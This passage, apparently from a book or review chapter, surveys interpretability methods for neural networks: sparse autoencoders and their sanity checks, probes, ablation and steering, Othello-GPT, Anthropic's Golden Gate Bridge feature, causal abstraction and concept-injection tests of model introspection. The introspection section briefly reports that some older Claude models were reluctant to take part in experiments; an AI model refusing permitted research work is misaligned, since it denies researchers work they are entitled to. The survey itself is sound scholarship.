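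### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a method for finding properties that nobody has named in advance. It is a second network, trained to break each of a model's activations into a few parts and then rebuild the activation from them. The method assumes that a model can represent far more features than it has units, by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and using only a few features at a time. Researchers call this the superposition hypothesis. An activation **x** is then approximately a weighted sum of directions:

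**x** ≈ z₁**d**₁ + z₂**d**₂ + … + zₘ**d**ₘ + **b**

Each **d** is a direction that the autoencoder has learned, each z is the strength of that feature in the current activation, and **b** is a constant. Most of the z's are zero. One part of the autoencoder, the encoder, works out the z's, and another, the decoder, stores the directions. In the original design, training minimises

(error in rebuilding **x**)² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

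where λ sets how heavily the training penalises the use of features.

A small example shows how the assumption can lead to a wrong description. Suppose an activation is (1.8, 2.4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activation exactly from the third direction at strength 3, or from the other two at strengths 1.8 and 2.4. The total strength is 3 for the first option and 4.2 for the second, so the penalty on total strength favours the first. If the model was in fact combining two separate features, the autoencoder's description is simple but wrong.

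Researchers have used the method to find features that respond to DNA sequences, to legal terms and, in one of Anthropic's Claude models, to the Golden Gate Bridge. These discoveries are impressive, partly because nobody told the autoencoder what to look for. But it is hard to know whether a feature is part of the model or a product of how the autoencoder describes the model, because nobody has a list of the model's true features to compare it with.

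### Testing sparse autoencoders against known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, got around this by creating artificial activations whose features they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 of them to make each activation. To imitate real text, they varied how often features appeared, from about 6 in every 100 activations to 3 in a million. They then trained four designs of sparse autoencoder, giving each the correct number of features to find and the correct number to use at a time.

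All four designs reconstructed the activations fairly well, with an explained variance of about 71 percent, where 100 percent is a perfect reconstruction and zero is no better than always using the average. But three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, almost all of them among the most common. An autoencoder loses little accuracy by missing a feature that occurs three times in a million, so accurate reconstruction is poor evidence that it has found the true features.

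The fourth design, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each activation and sets the rest to zero. It recovered 43 percent of the features. In an easier test where every feature was equally common, it recovered 99.9 percent, while the other three designs still found almost none. These results count more against particular designs than against the general approach, although even TopK missed most of the features in the more realistic test.

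The researchers then studied real activations from Gemma-2-2B, Google's small language model. Nobody knows the model's true features, so the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed at random values or kept close to their starting values. If the usual measures of quality detect real features, these partly random versions should do much worse. The table shows the main comparison, for a design called BatchTopK.

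| Measure | Fully trained | Best partly random version |
|---|---|---|
| How well a description predicts when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well a single feature identifies a topic or other property | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How cleanly changing features edits a fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The editing test might replace features of Paris with those of Tokyo. The model's output should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language its people speak. The size of the dictionary partly explains the result on the second measure, because at least one of its 73,728 features will probably match a given topic fairly well by accident.

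The near-ties are less damaging than they look, because the scores of 0.69 and 0.73 come from different versions. The version with fixed random directions scored 0.69 for identifying properties but only 0.55 for editing. The version that scored 0.73 for editing could adjust its directions, as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Within that limit, a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so 0.6 would be a substantial move towards the feature.

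Full training also gave statistically better results in most comparisons, including 21 of 30 for identifying properties and 20 of 30 for editing. Even so, the study shows that a high score on these measures is not enough without knowing what a partly random version would score. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself. They also cite earlier work that found interpretable features in untrained language models, whose weights were entirely random, so an untrained model is another useful comparison.

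On real activations, partly random versions of TopK also came close to the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's earlier advantage was an artefact of the simplified test. This doesn't follow from their evidence, because they also argue that the measures used on real activations can't show whether an autoencoder has found the right features. TopK also did best on separate artificial data in which features tended to occur together, as they do in real text.

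Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether features in TopK autoencoders stayed active when a text was paraphrased. As they increased the number of features allowed per activation from 32 to 128, the share of rare features that survived a paraphrase fell from 65 to 50 percent, even though the autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately. Many rare features ranked only just high enough to be selected, so a small change in wording could exclude them. Training the autoencoder to keep such features ranked above their closest competitors raised their survival by about 9 percentage points. However, a feature can survive a paraphrase even if the model doesn't use it.

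In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in different contexts and measured how the model's output changed. Few features had one consistent effect. A feature tied to a fact, such as the country a city is in, tended to have more orderly effects than one that helped the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt. A clear description of when a feature is active is therefore a poor guide to what it does.

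### What a positive reading establishes

If a probe, a similarity match or a sparse feature appears to reveal the concept TREE in a language model, it shows at least that the activations differ in a regular way between the texts about trees and the others that the researcher used. This is an internal form of discrimination. Several checks can make it better evidence of a concept:

| Check | What a failure would suggest |
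|---|---|
| Test on new trees and new sentences | The method memorised the examples |
| Train on arbitrary labels | The probe is powerful enough to learn almost anything |
| Repeat with an untrained model or partly random features | The result comes from the method, not from what the model learned |
| Include shrubs, lampposts and family trees | The activations track plants, height or the word "tree" |
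| Use paraphrases, negations and other languages | The result depends on particular wording |
| Alter the activations and observe the behaviour | The model carries the information but doesn't use it |

Researchers should choose the items and the passing scores before they look inside the model. Otherwise, with thousands of units and features to search, they will find one that seems to fit. They should also be careful in interpreting a negative result, because the model may store the information in a form that the chosen probe can't read.

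Concept cells do unusually well on the check for changes in format, because they respond to names as well as faces. They are also active during recall, when the person or thing is out of sight. But the recordings can't show what would happen to a patient's thinking if those neurons stopped firing.

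## Changing internal states to see what they do

Researchers can change a neural network's internal state to see what it does, but they can't switch off a patient's concept cells to find out what the patient can no longer think about. They run the network on an input, pause it at one layer, change some of the numbers in the activation, and then run the remaining layers. Because the input is the same as before, any difference in the output comes from the change.

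A powerful probe might compute something the network never does, and changing the network's internal states can help detect this. In an example from Goldstein and Levinstein, a probe that has learned the rules of a board game works out the position from activations that record only the moves. Changing the part of the activation that the probe reads would then have no sensible effect on the network's play.

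If a state represents X for a network, changing it from one value of X to another should change the network's X-related behaviour to match the new value and leave its other behaviour alone. The prediction has to be this specific because a change in output alone doesn't reveal what the altered part was for. Damaging almost any part of a radio, for example, changes the sound.

### Ablation, patching and steering

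Ablation removes part of an activation, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value. Patching replaces that part with the value it has for a different input. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activation. Suppose a layer has two units, and the first unit is positive when the subject of a sentence is plural and negative when it is singular. The activation is (3, 1) for "The keys to the cabinet" and (−2, 5) for "The key to the drawer". The table shows three edits to the activation for the first phrase.

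| Edit | New activation | Expected effect on the next word |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the first unit | (0, 1) | No preference between "are" and "is" |
| Patch the first unit from the other sentence | (−2, 1) | "is" |
| Steer by adding (−6, 0) | (−3, 1) | "is" |

After any of these edits, the model should still continue the sentence as one about a cabinet. In real models, a property usually lies along a direction **d** that involves many units. If **d** has length 1, ablating it means subtracting the activation's component in that direction:

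**h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **d**)**d**

An ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the state, because another part may do the same job. Steering can show that a direction can influence the output, but the network may never use it that way. Patching has the advantage of using values that the network produces for real inputs, but it may still combine old and new values in a way the network never does.

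### Othello-GPT

A well-known early test of this kind used the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

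In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves such as "F5 D6 C3". Nobody gave it the rules or told it that the squares form a grid. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and another from far fewer championship games. The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47 percent of the time.

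| Network | Illegal moves predicted | Lowest error, linear probe | Lowest error, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Memorised games can't explain the low rate of illegal moves. When the researchers removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate rose only to 0.02 percent. The nonlinear probe did little better than the linear one on the untrained network, so the probe's power alone doesn't explain its success on the trained networks.

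To test whether the network used the board state, the researchers picked a square and adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. Changing a single layer was not enough, because the next layer could restore the original disc using information from the unedited earlier moves. So they edited the fourth layer and every layer after it.

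They did this for 1,000 positions that could arise in legal play and 1,000 that could not. If the altered board allowed, say, eight legal moves, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted as errors every illegal move included and every legal one left out. Judged by the altered board, the network's predictions without the edit averaged 2.68 errors on the reachable boards and 2.59 on the unreachable ones. With the edit, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06. Each illegal move on the list displaces a legal one and counts as two errors, so an average of 0.12 means about one wrong move in every 17 positions.

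The result for unreachable boards is especially strong evidence that the network was using something like a board to predict moves, since no sequence of legal moves could have led to those boards.

### A simpler code and many local rules

The linear probes had failed because the researchers described each disc as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported that Othello-GPT instead encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when m × t = +1 and white when m × t = −1. A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them, so it couldn't recover the colours. Once the researchers labelled discs "mine" or "yours", they could read the board with a linear probe and change the network's predictions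 with simple vector arithmetic.

The edits also don't show how the network gets from the board to the legal moves. It could apply one general rule about trapping discs everywhere, or hundreds of local rules, such as "C4 is legal if D4 is yours and E4 is mine". Editing the disc on D4 would have the right effect in either case. The same work found hints that the network may have several separate circuits (groups of connected parts that do a particular job) for predicting legal moves late in the game. This is slight evidence that at least part of the behaviour comes from a collection of rules.

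*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) concludes from training on Othello that language models can learn the rules of a complex system instead of just memorising patterns. Local rules fall between the two, since they would work in games the network had never seen but wouldn't amount to a general concept of trapping. A researcher could test for the general concept by excluding from the training data every game in which a player traps discs along a particular line of squares, then checking whether the network still predicts such moves.

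Finding that a system uses a general rule would still leave some of its abilities untested. The machine learning researcher Andrew Ng cited Othello-GPT in 2023 as evidence that language models build models of the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) accepts that the network has a representation of the board and uses it. But this doesn't show that the trained network could work out the rules of another game from examples. Two travellers with the same map could find equally good routes through a city, even if only one could map a new city.

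### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Othello-GPT is a small network trained on a single game. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a large chatbot, including the Golden Gate Bridge feature. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the tests that followed.

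The feature responded to the bridge's name, to indirect descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions of the bridge in different languages, and to pictures of it. A feature for bridges or for famous landmarks would do the same, so the researchers checked what else activated it. It responded weakly to some similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks, but reached its highest levels only for the Golden Gate Bridge.

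The researchers then fixed the feature's strength at ten times its highest normal value, a form of steering called clamping. Claude began to bring conversations on any topic back to the bridge. It would normally say it had no physical form, but when asked with the feature clamped, it claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge and described its orange colour, towers and cables.

Clamping could have made the model treat every conversation as being about the bridge, or it could have just made words such as "orange" and "cables" more likely. The reply fit the question by describing a physical form, but text about the bridge contains many such descriptions. The later layers also received a value far beyond any they had received in training. Wu points out that amplifying a feature this much doesn't show that the model can make every inference about the bridge.

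A better test would keep the feature within its normal range and look for an effect that has little to do with words about bridges. A prompt might say that Ana is halfway across the Golden Gate Bridge and ask how many hours behind London her watch should be. Researchers could then replace the Golden Gate feature with one for the Brooklyn Bridge. If the model uses these features to work out where Ana is, its answer should change from eight to five, and it should still give her name correctly. If the swap only made words about the Brooklyn Bridge more likely, the model would probably not answer "five".

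Such a result would show that the edit changed what the model treated as true, but not necessarily that the feature was one of the model's own units. In the tests on Gemma, partly random autoencoders edited facts roughly as cleanly as fully trained ones.

### Whether a feature amounts to conceptual understanding

Beckmann and Queloz argue that features like this one give language models a form of conceptual understanding. They take understanding something to mean grasping how it is connected. A concept connects the different ways a thing can appear, and the Golden Gate feature does this for names, descriptions and pictures. Because the feature also affects what the model writes, they regard it as more than a passive trace of the input.

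Beckmann and Queloz add that features are connected to each other. Each block of a transformer contains a multi-layer perceptron, which can respond to one active feature by activating others. When a "cat" feature is active, for instance, the perceptron might activate "mammal" and "furriness". Beckmann and Queloz compare this to the way someone who understands BACHELOR connects it with UNMARRIED and MAN. They conclude that models have something that works like conceptual understanding, alongside cruder mechanisms such as memorised phrases.

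The evidence is strong for grouping but weaker for inference. A model could use a fixed link from "Golden Gate Bridge" to "San Francisco" to retrieve a fact without reasoning, much as the pigeons in the colour and line experiment could have relied on a chain of associations. To test for inference, a researcher could invent a structure called the Harrow Span, tell the model that it is a suspension bridge, and ask what would happen if someone cut its main cables. If ablating the model's "suspension bridge" feature made this answer worse but didn't affect its answers about other invented structures, the grouping would be contributing to the conclusion.

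Better evidence of a general procedure comes from a small network that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to answer the rest correctly. They found that its method combined waves of different frequencies, and confirmed by ablation that the network depended on this method. Beckmann and Queloz count this as an understanding of principles, which they distinguish from conceptual understanding. The experiment shows that a network can compute new answers by a general method, but not that the Golden Gate feature is part of such a method.

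Recombination is also hard to establish, because a simple sum of the features for ORANGE, GREY, BRIDGE and TOWER is the same for an orange bridge beside a grey tower as for a grey bridge beside an orange tower. A transformer can avoid this problem by using attention, a mechanism that copies information between tokens, to add "orange" to the vector for the token "bridge". The features and attention together would then provide the ability to recombine ideas, which Shea expects concepts to have. Researchers could test for this ability by swapping the two colours between the vectors and asking the model which structure is grey.

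Beckmann and Queloz also consider the requirement that a thinker be able to misapply a concept. They suggest that Claude's claim to be a bridge resembles such a mistake, but the experimenters forced it. An unforced mistake would be more relevant, such as the feature becoming fully active for a similar red bridge in Lisbon. Their better argument is that training can give functions to a model's internal states, so that activating the feature for the wrong bridge would count as an error.

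### Edits that create a false connection

An edit may connect parts of a network that have nothing to do with each other in normal use. In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described edits that appeared to control a feature but worked through a direction that was inactive on ordinary inputs. Others replied that using such a direction isn't necessarily a problem.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a related illusion that involves directions the network does use. They imagine a language model that correctly writes "is" after "the man next to the counter" and after "the woman next to the counter". One number in its activation records gender, but the later layers ignore it. Another controls the verb, with values below zero producing "is" and values above zero producing "are". The activations might be:

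- man: (−1, −0.5)
- woman: (1, −0.5)

Now suppose a researcher patches the diagonal direction, which mixes the two numbers equally. The activations differ by (2, 0), which has a component of (1, 1) along the diagonal. Patching from "woman" into "man" therefore gives (−1, −0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.5), and the model now writes "are". It looks as if the model makes verbs plural for women, although gender has no effect on its verbs. The edit itself turned a difference in gender into a change in the verb.

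A researcher is unlikely to choose this direction by hand, but computer programs often search for whichever direction makes the edits work best. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such false features in real models, on a grammatical agreement task and a two-digit addition task. Ablation would expose the false feature in the example, because removing the gender number doesn't change the model's ordinary behaviour.

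### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

Researchers also use patching to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Suppose a network receives four items and must determine whether the first two match, whether the last two match, and whether those two answers agree, but outputs only the final answer. For A, A, B, C, the intermediate answers are "yes" and "no", so the final answer is "no". For D, E, F, F, they are "no" and "yes", so the final answer is also "no". If one part of the network stores the first intermediate answer, patching that part's activity from the second list into the run on the first should make both intermediate answers "no" and change the final answer to "yes".

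The intermediate answer may be spread over many units, so researchers convert the activation into a new set of numbers, patch some of them, and convert the result back. They then count how often the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. This approach is called causal abstraction because it treats the algorithm as a simplified description of causes and effects in the network.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test becomes uninformative if the mapping can take any form. The proof assumes, among other things, that the network solves the task, that different inputs always produce different activations, and that some activation at each layer can produce any given output. A sufficiently flexible mapping can then identify the input from the activation, compute what the algorithm would do, and choose an activation that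 makes the network give that answer. The mapping itself carries out the algorithm, just as a powerful probe can compute a board position from a list of moves.

They also showed that this can happen in practice. One task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". With a flexible mapping, an algorithm for this task correctly predicted the outputs of patched language models 100 percent of the time, even though the models had random weights and couldn't do the task. With linear mappings, the predictions were nearly perfect only once a model had been fully trained.

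### Restricting the mapping

The simplest remedy is to decide before the test to allow only linear mappings, or only rotations. This prevents the mapping from carrying out an arbitrary algorithm, but a network may store some information in a form that a linear mapping can't capture. Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend the restriction only where researchers have reason to expect linear features. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh accuracy against the complexity of the mapping, and nobody has found a principled way to do so. The false gender feature also shows that a linear mapping can mislead.

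Researchers should therefore test the mapping on items they did not use to choose it. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained their flexible mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. As with probes, researchers should also try the same kind of mapping on an untrained network.

To support a claim about where a network stores something, researchers also have to assign each variable its own part of the network, or its own set of directions, with no overlap. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under edits doesn't show where each variable is represented. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the example of a circuit for the matching task that computes the first intermediate answer and the final answer, but never separately computes whether the last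 two items match. A mapping can still recover that missing answer by checking whether the other two answers agree, and so translate the circuit exactly into one that does compute it.

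## Checking a model's reports about itself

Researchers can check a language model's reports about itself by changing an activation, asking the model about it and comparing the answer with the change they made. This comes close to setting a mental state and then checking whether the subject reports it correctly, which psychologists can't do with people. The check matters because a model could sound introspective just by imitating the people whose text it learned from.

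### Four requirements

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four requirements that a model's description of its internal state must meet to demonstrate introspective awareness.

| Requirement | Meaning | A report that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | A model claims to have added two numbers by carrying the one, when it used another method |
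| Grounding | If the state had been different, the description would have been different too | "I am a transformer-based language model", which is true but which the model learned to write in training |
| Internality | The state affects the description directly, and not through text the model has already written | After several sentences about bridges, a steered model remarks that it seems obsessed with bridges |
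| Metacognitive representation | The model registers that it is in the state before it describes the state | Researchers stimulate the word "love", and a model asked for its thoughts writes "I am thinking about love" |

In the last example, a natural reply to the question begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation then makes "love" the most likely next word. The model could produce the whole sentence without registering anything about its own state. To make this less likely, Lindsey asked models whether they noticed an unexpected thought. Being more likely to write "love" doesn't answer that question, so the model needs a further step to get from the stimulated concept to "yes". He regards this as indirect evidence and accepts that he didn't demonstrate the fourth requirement directly.

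### Concept injection

Lindsey's main method, concept injection, is a form of steering. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Record the model's activation for a prompt that involves a concept, and subtract its activation for a comparison prompt. The difference is the concept vector.
2. Tell the model that researchers may have injected a thought into its activations, and ask whether it notices one.
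3. Add the vector at one layer on some trials, and add nothing on the control trials.
4. Compare the answers.

Lindsey made one vector by taking the model's activation for a prompt written in capital letters and subtracting its activation for a control prompt. When he injected this vector into Claude Opus 4.1, the model reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before it had written anything about loudness, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words.

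Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20 percent of the time, and only when he chose a suitable layer and strength for the injection. The best layer was about two thirds of the way through the model. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part, and versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests did better. A low score can therefore reflect how a model has learned to respond to such questions.

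The value of a 20 percent success rate as evidence depends on how often the model gives false alarms. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports that Lindsey's production models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. If half of all trials contained an injection and the false-alarm rate were 3 percent, a positive report would be good evidence, making it about 87 percent likely that an injection had taken place (0.20 / 0.23). A denial would be almost worthless as evidence, since it would lower the probability only from 50 to about 45 percent.

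Even a successful report is only partly verified. Opus 4.1 also described the loud thought as "overly intense" and wrote that it stood out unnaturally. Lindsey could confirm that he had injected something related to capital letters, but he had no measurement to check the other details against. The model may have invented them because the prompt suggested that something strange would happen.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model described the word as an accident. When he also injected a "bread" vector into the activations before the reply, the model described the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the visible text. This ability was most sensitive to an earlier layer than the ability to detect injected thoughts, which suggests that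 "introspection" may cover several separate mechanisms.

### What a detection might amount to

Critics have proposed simpler explanations for these detections. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Hahami and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that an injection can make a model more likely to answer "yes" in general. A yes-or-no question can't distinguish this effect from detection unless the researcher also asks unrelated questions. Results from harder versions of the test, in which the model had to deal with ten sentences, held up against this criticism.

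Singh and colleagues argued in 2026 that models may detect only that something is abnormal, just as a driver who hears a strange noise may know that something is wrong with the car but not what. Ferrara reports that Singh and colleagues found that models couldn't reliably tell a change to their internal states from a change to their input. If a model treats an injected TREE vector as though someone had written about trees, it may be reporting what it takes the text to be about.

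Zou and colleagues reply that noticing an internal change is a form of introspection, as long as the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change into words. This is a reasonable use of the term, but a model could notice a change without having any access to the concept involved, so detection alone is very weak evidence about concepts. Later studies tested detection, location and content separately.

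### Asking after the vector has gone

In Lindsey's first experiment, the vector could still be acting on the model while it answered. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *Latent Introspection*. They added a concept vector to the middle third of the layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model anyone can download, while it processed a fixed exchange between a user and an assistant. They then removed the vector before asking the model whether someone had injected a concept. The text was the same with or without the injection, so the model could detect it only through the stored results of its earlier processing.

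When the researchers asked only the question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. They then added a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states and summarised Lindsey's findings. With the document, the injection raised the probability from 0.8 to 39.9 percent. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

The injection barely changed answers to control questions about plain facts, such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. But it shifted answers to control questions that often mislead people, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. In several conditions, these answers shifted more than the answers about injection. Some of the effect may therefore come from the model becoming less certain.

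The researchers also asked the model which of nine concepts they had injected. They measured how much information its choices carried about the right answer; perfect identification would give 3.17 bits. The explanatory document raised the figure from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, and the best of their 24 combinations of question and document reached 1.66. With that combination, the model identified "programming" 99.9 percent of the time and "death" 89 percent, but never identified "cats" or "bread".

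This rules out the idea that the model registered only a general disturbance. It doesn't show that the model recognised an injected thought as such, since a vector for programming could make "programming" the model's most likely choice from any list. The percentages also come from layer 62 of 64. The signal weakened in the last two or three layers, so the model's final answers showed less of it than its earlier activations did.

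Prompt wording had a large and inconsistent effect on accuracy. A vague question about whether a concept seemed especially salient produced 68 percent accuracy on its own and 84 percent when meaningless filler text came before it (guessing would give 50). The explanatory document lowered the accuracy of a Llama model with 70 billion weights from 75.2 to 37.9 percent. A model that fails with one prompt may still have the ability, but researchers who try many prompts and report only the best result will exaggerate how reliable the ability is.

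### Locating the change

Zou and colleagues avoided yes-or-no answers altogether. Their prompt contained ten labelled tokens, and they either injected a concept vector at one of them or changed nothing. The model had to give the label of the altered token or answer "none", and they scored only its first output token. They tested three small models from different companies, using six sets of labels:

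| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 percent of the time. The models scored below that when the researchers injected random vectors. Accuracy was also low when the researchers wrote the concept's name at the position without an injection, which is some evidence against the idea that the models mistake an injection for ordinary text. However, the scores are favourable because the researchers had kept the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials. Llama also did very badly with some labels. When the digits were in random order, it named a position in 87 percent of the runs where nothing had changed.

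To find the mechanism, the researchers patched attention heads, the units that carry out attention in each layer. A set of 32 heads in the middle layers, which they called gate heads, influenced whether the model reported any change. One or two "router" heads in a later layer helped select the position. When the gate heads received values from an injection at one position and the router heads received values from an injection at another, the model usually reported the router heads' position. Restoring the gate heads to their normal values suppressed the report even when the router heads still carried the position.

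The reports therefore depend on identifiable internal parts, which supports the claim that they meet Lindsey's grounding and internality requirements. But the model only has to report where a change occurred, so it could locate a TREE vector perfectly without being able to connect it with trees.

### Models that could not tell

Ferrara reached a much more negative conclusion from eight downloadable models with 0.5 billion to 15 billion weights. He altered an activation, an attention head or a sparse-autoencoder feature while a model worked on an ordinary test question, then asked the model whether its computation had changed. In "sham" runs he asked the same thing but altered nothing. AUROC is the probability that a model shows stronger signs of detection in a randomly chosen altered run than in a randomly chosen sham run, with ties counting half. The models scored about 0.5007, and guessing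 scores 0.5.

The models contained the information needed to report the changes. A linear probe distinguished altered from unaltered runs with accuracies of 95.8 and 75.0 percent in the two models for which Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the changes. A model that he trained to report such changes correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs in a test with directions not used in training. One Qwen model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but it expressed less confidence after an alteration, and this confidence score distinguished altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

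Ferrara also planned two stricter controls: a random change that disrupted the output as much as the real one, and a second model that saw only the visible text. He fully achieved the first for only one of the eight models and used only the weakest version of the second. These gaps would matter more if the models had succeeded, because the controls are meant to test whether a success has another explanation.

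Ferrara's conclusion that current open-weight models cannot introspect on this kind of change is too broad, because Zou and colleagues found above-chance reports in models of similar size. They had selected the concepts, layers and strengths that worked best, whereas Ferrara made varied changes and asked general questions. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found almost nothing when they asked their question without an explanation. Together, these results suggest that some models can report some injections under favourable conditions, but that their ordinary statements about themselves are a poor guide to what happens inside them.

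### Comparing a model with an observer

Researchers can also test self-knowledge without altering the model. Nisbett and Wilson required people's explanations to be more accurate than an observer's guesses, and the same standard applies to a model's predictions of its own behaviour. A researcher might ask a model whether its answer to some question would be an even number, then ask it that question separately. According to Zou and colleagues, Binder and colleagues found in 2025 that models predicted their own behaviour better than an observer model with equal training did.

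This advantage suggests that the model uses something the observer lacks. But its prediction need not report a current state. The model could simulate being asked the question and describe the resulting answer, much as a person predicts their order at a restaurant by thinking about the menu. Such a prediction could be right even if the model had no information about how it chooses.

In 2025, Siyuan Song and colleagues found no such advantage for knowledge of language. They compared models' answers to questions about sentences with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers about grammar matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. Both measurements showed that the models had a good deal of grammatical knowledge, so the failure was in self-knowledge.

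### The Jacobian lens

These experiments start with a concept the researcher has chosen. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) instead looked for every state that a model is ready to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in an activation would affect the words the model writes now or later, averaged over 1,000 prompts.

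Suppose a layer has two units. Averaged over many prompts, raising the first by 0.1 raises the score for the word "tree" by 0.3, and raising the second by 0.1 lowers that score by 0.1. The lens vector for "tree" is then (3, −1), and an activation of (2, 1) scores 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. The real method also rescales the activation and repeats the calculation for every token in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the activation tends to make the model say. The method averages over many prompts because, in any one text, a state might lead to the word "tree" for reasons that have nothing to do with trees.

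Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the states that can be built from a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for at most 10 percent of the variation in activations at any layer. It accounts for 6 to 7 percent of a typical concept vector, made from the prompt "Tell me about" and a word.

The small part of a concept's representation that lies inside the J-space largely controls what the model reports. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When the researchers swapped the J-space part of its concept for that of another item, the new item entered the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the part outside the J-space at the same strength had this effect in 5 percent.

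The researchers also revisited injected thoughts by beginning the model's reply with a claim that it had detected one. Its most likely answer was then "elephant", although nobody had injected anything. The lens showed that "elephant" was already active while the model processed the question, so the named concept did correspond to something inside the model, even though the claim of an injection was false. When the researchers injected "lightning" during the question, the model named lightning instead. Because they had supplied the claim of detection, this experiment tests whether a model can name a state, not whether it notices one.

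### What the J-space does besides reporting

The lens picks out states by their effect on words, so it's unsurprising that they affect reports, but the model also reasons with them. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 90 such prompts, swapping the J-space part of the unspoken concept produced the matching new answer 61 percent of the time. Swapping the rest of the concept did so 28 percent of the time, and only 6 percent when the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

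Other tasks don't depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked what the language was, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, the model kept track of a line's length so that it could break the line at the right place, but the number entered the J-space only when a question required it.

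The researchers also suppressed the ten most active J-space directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. The strongest version, which covered the most layers, had very different effects on different tasks:

| Little affected | Badly affected |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Reasoning in two steps |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Completing analogies |
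| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable | Translating and summarising |
| Finding an answer in a given passage | Writing sonnets |

Suppression reduced the model's performance on arithmetic word problems much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the written steps held what the J-space would otherwise have to hold. Suppression also made the model's accounts of its own experience more mechanical, but it did the same to the model's descriptions of other people's experiences, so the effect is weak evidence that the original accounts were introspective.

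### Outside assessments

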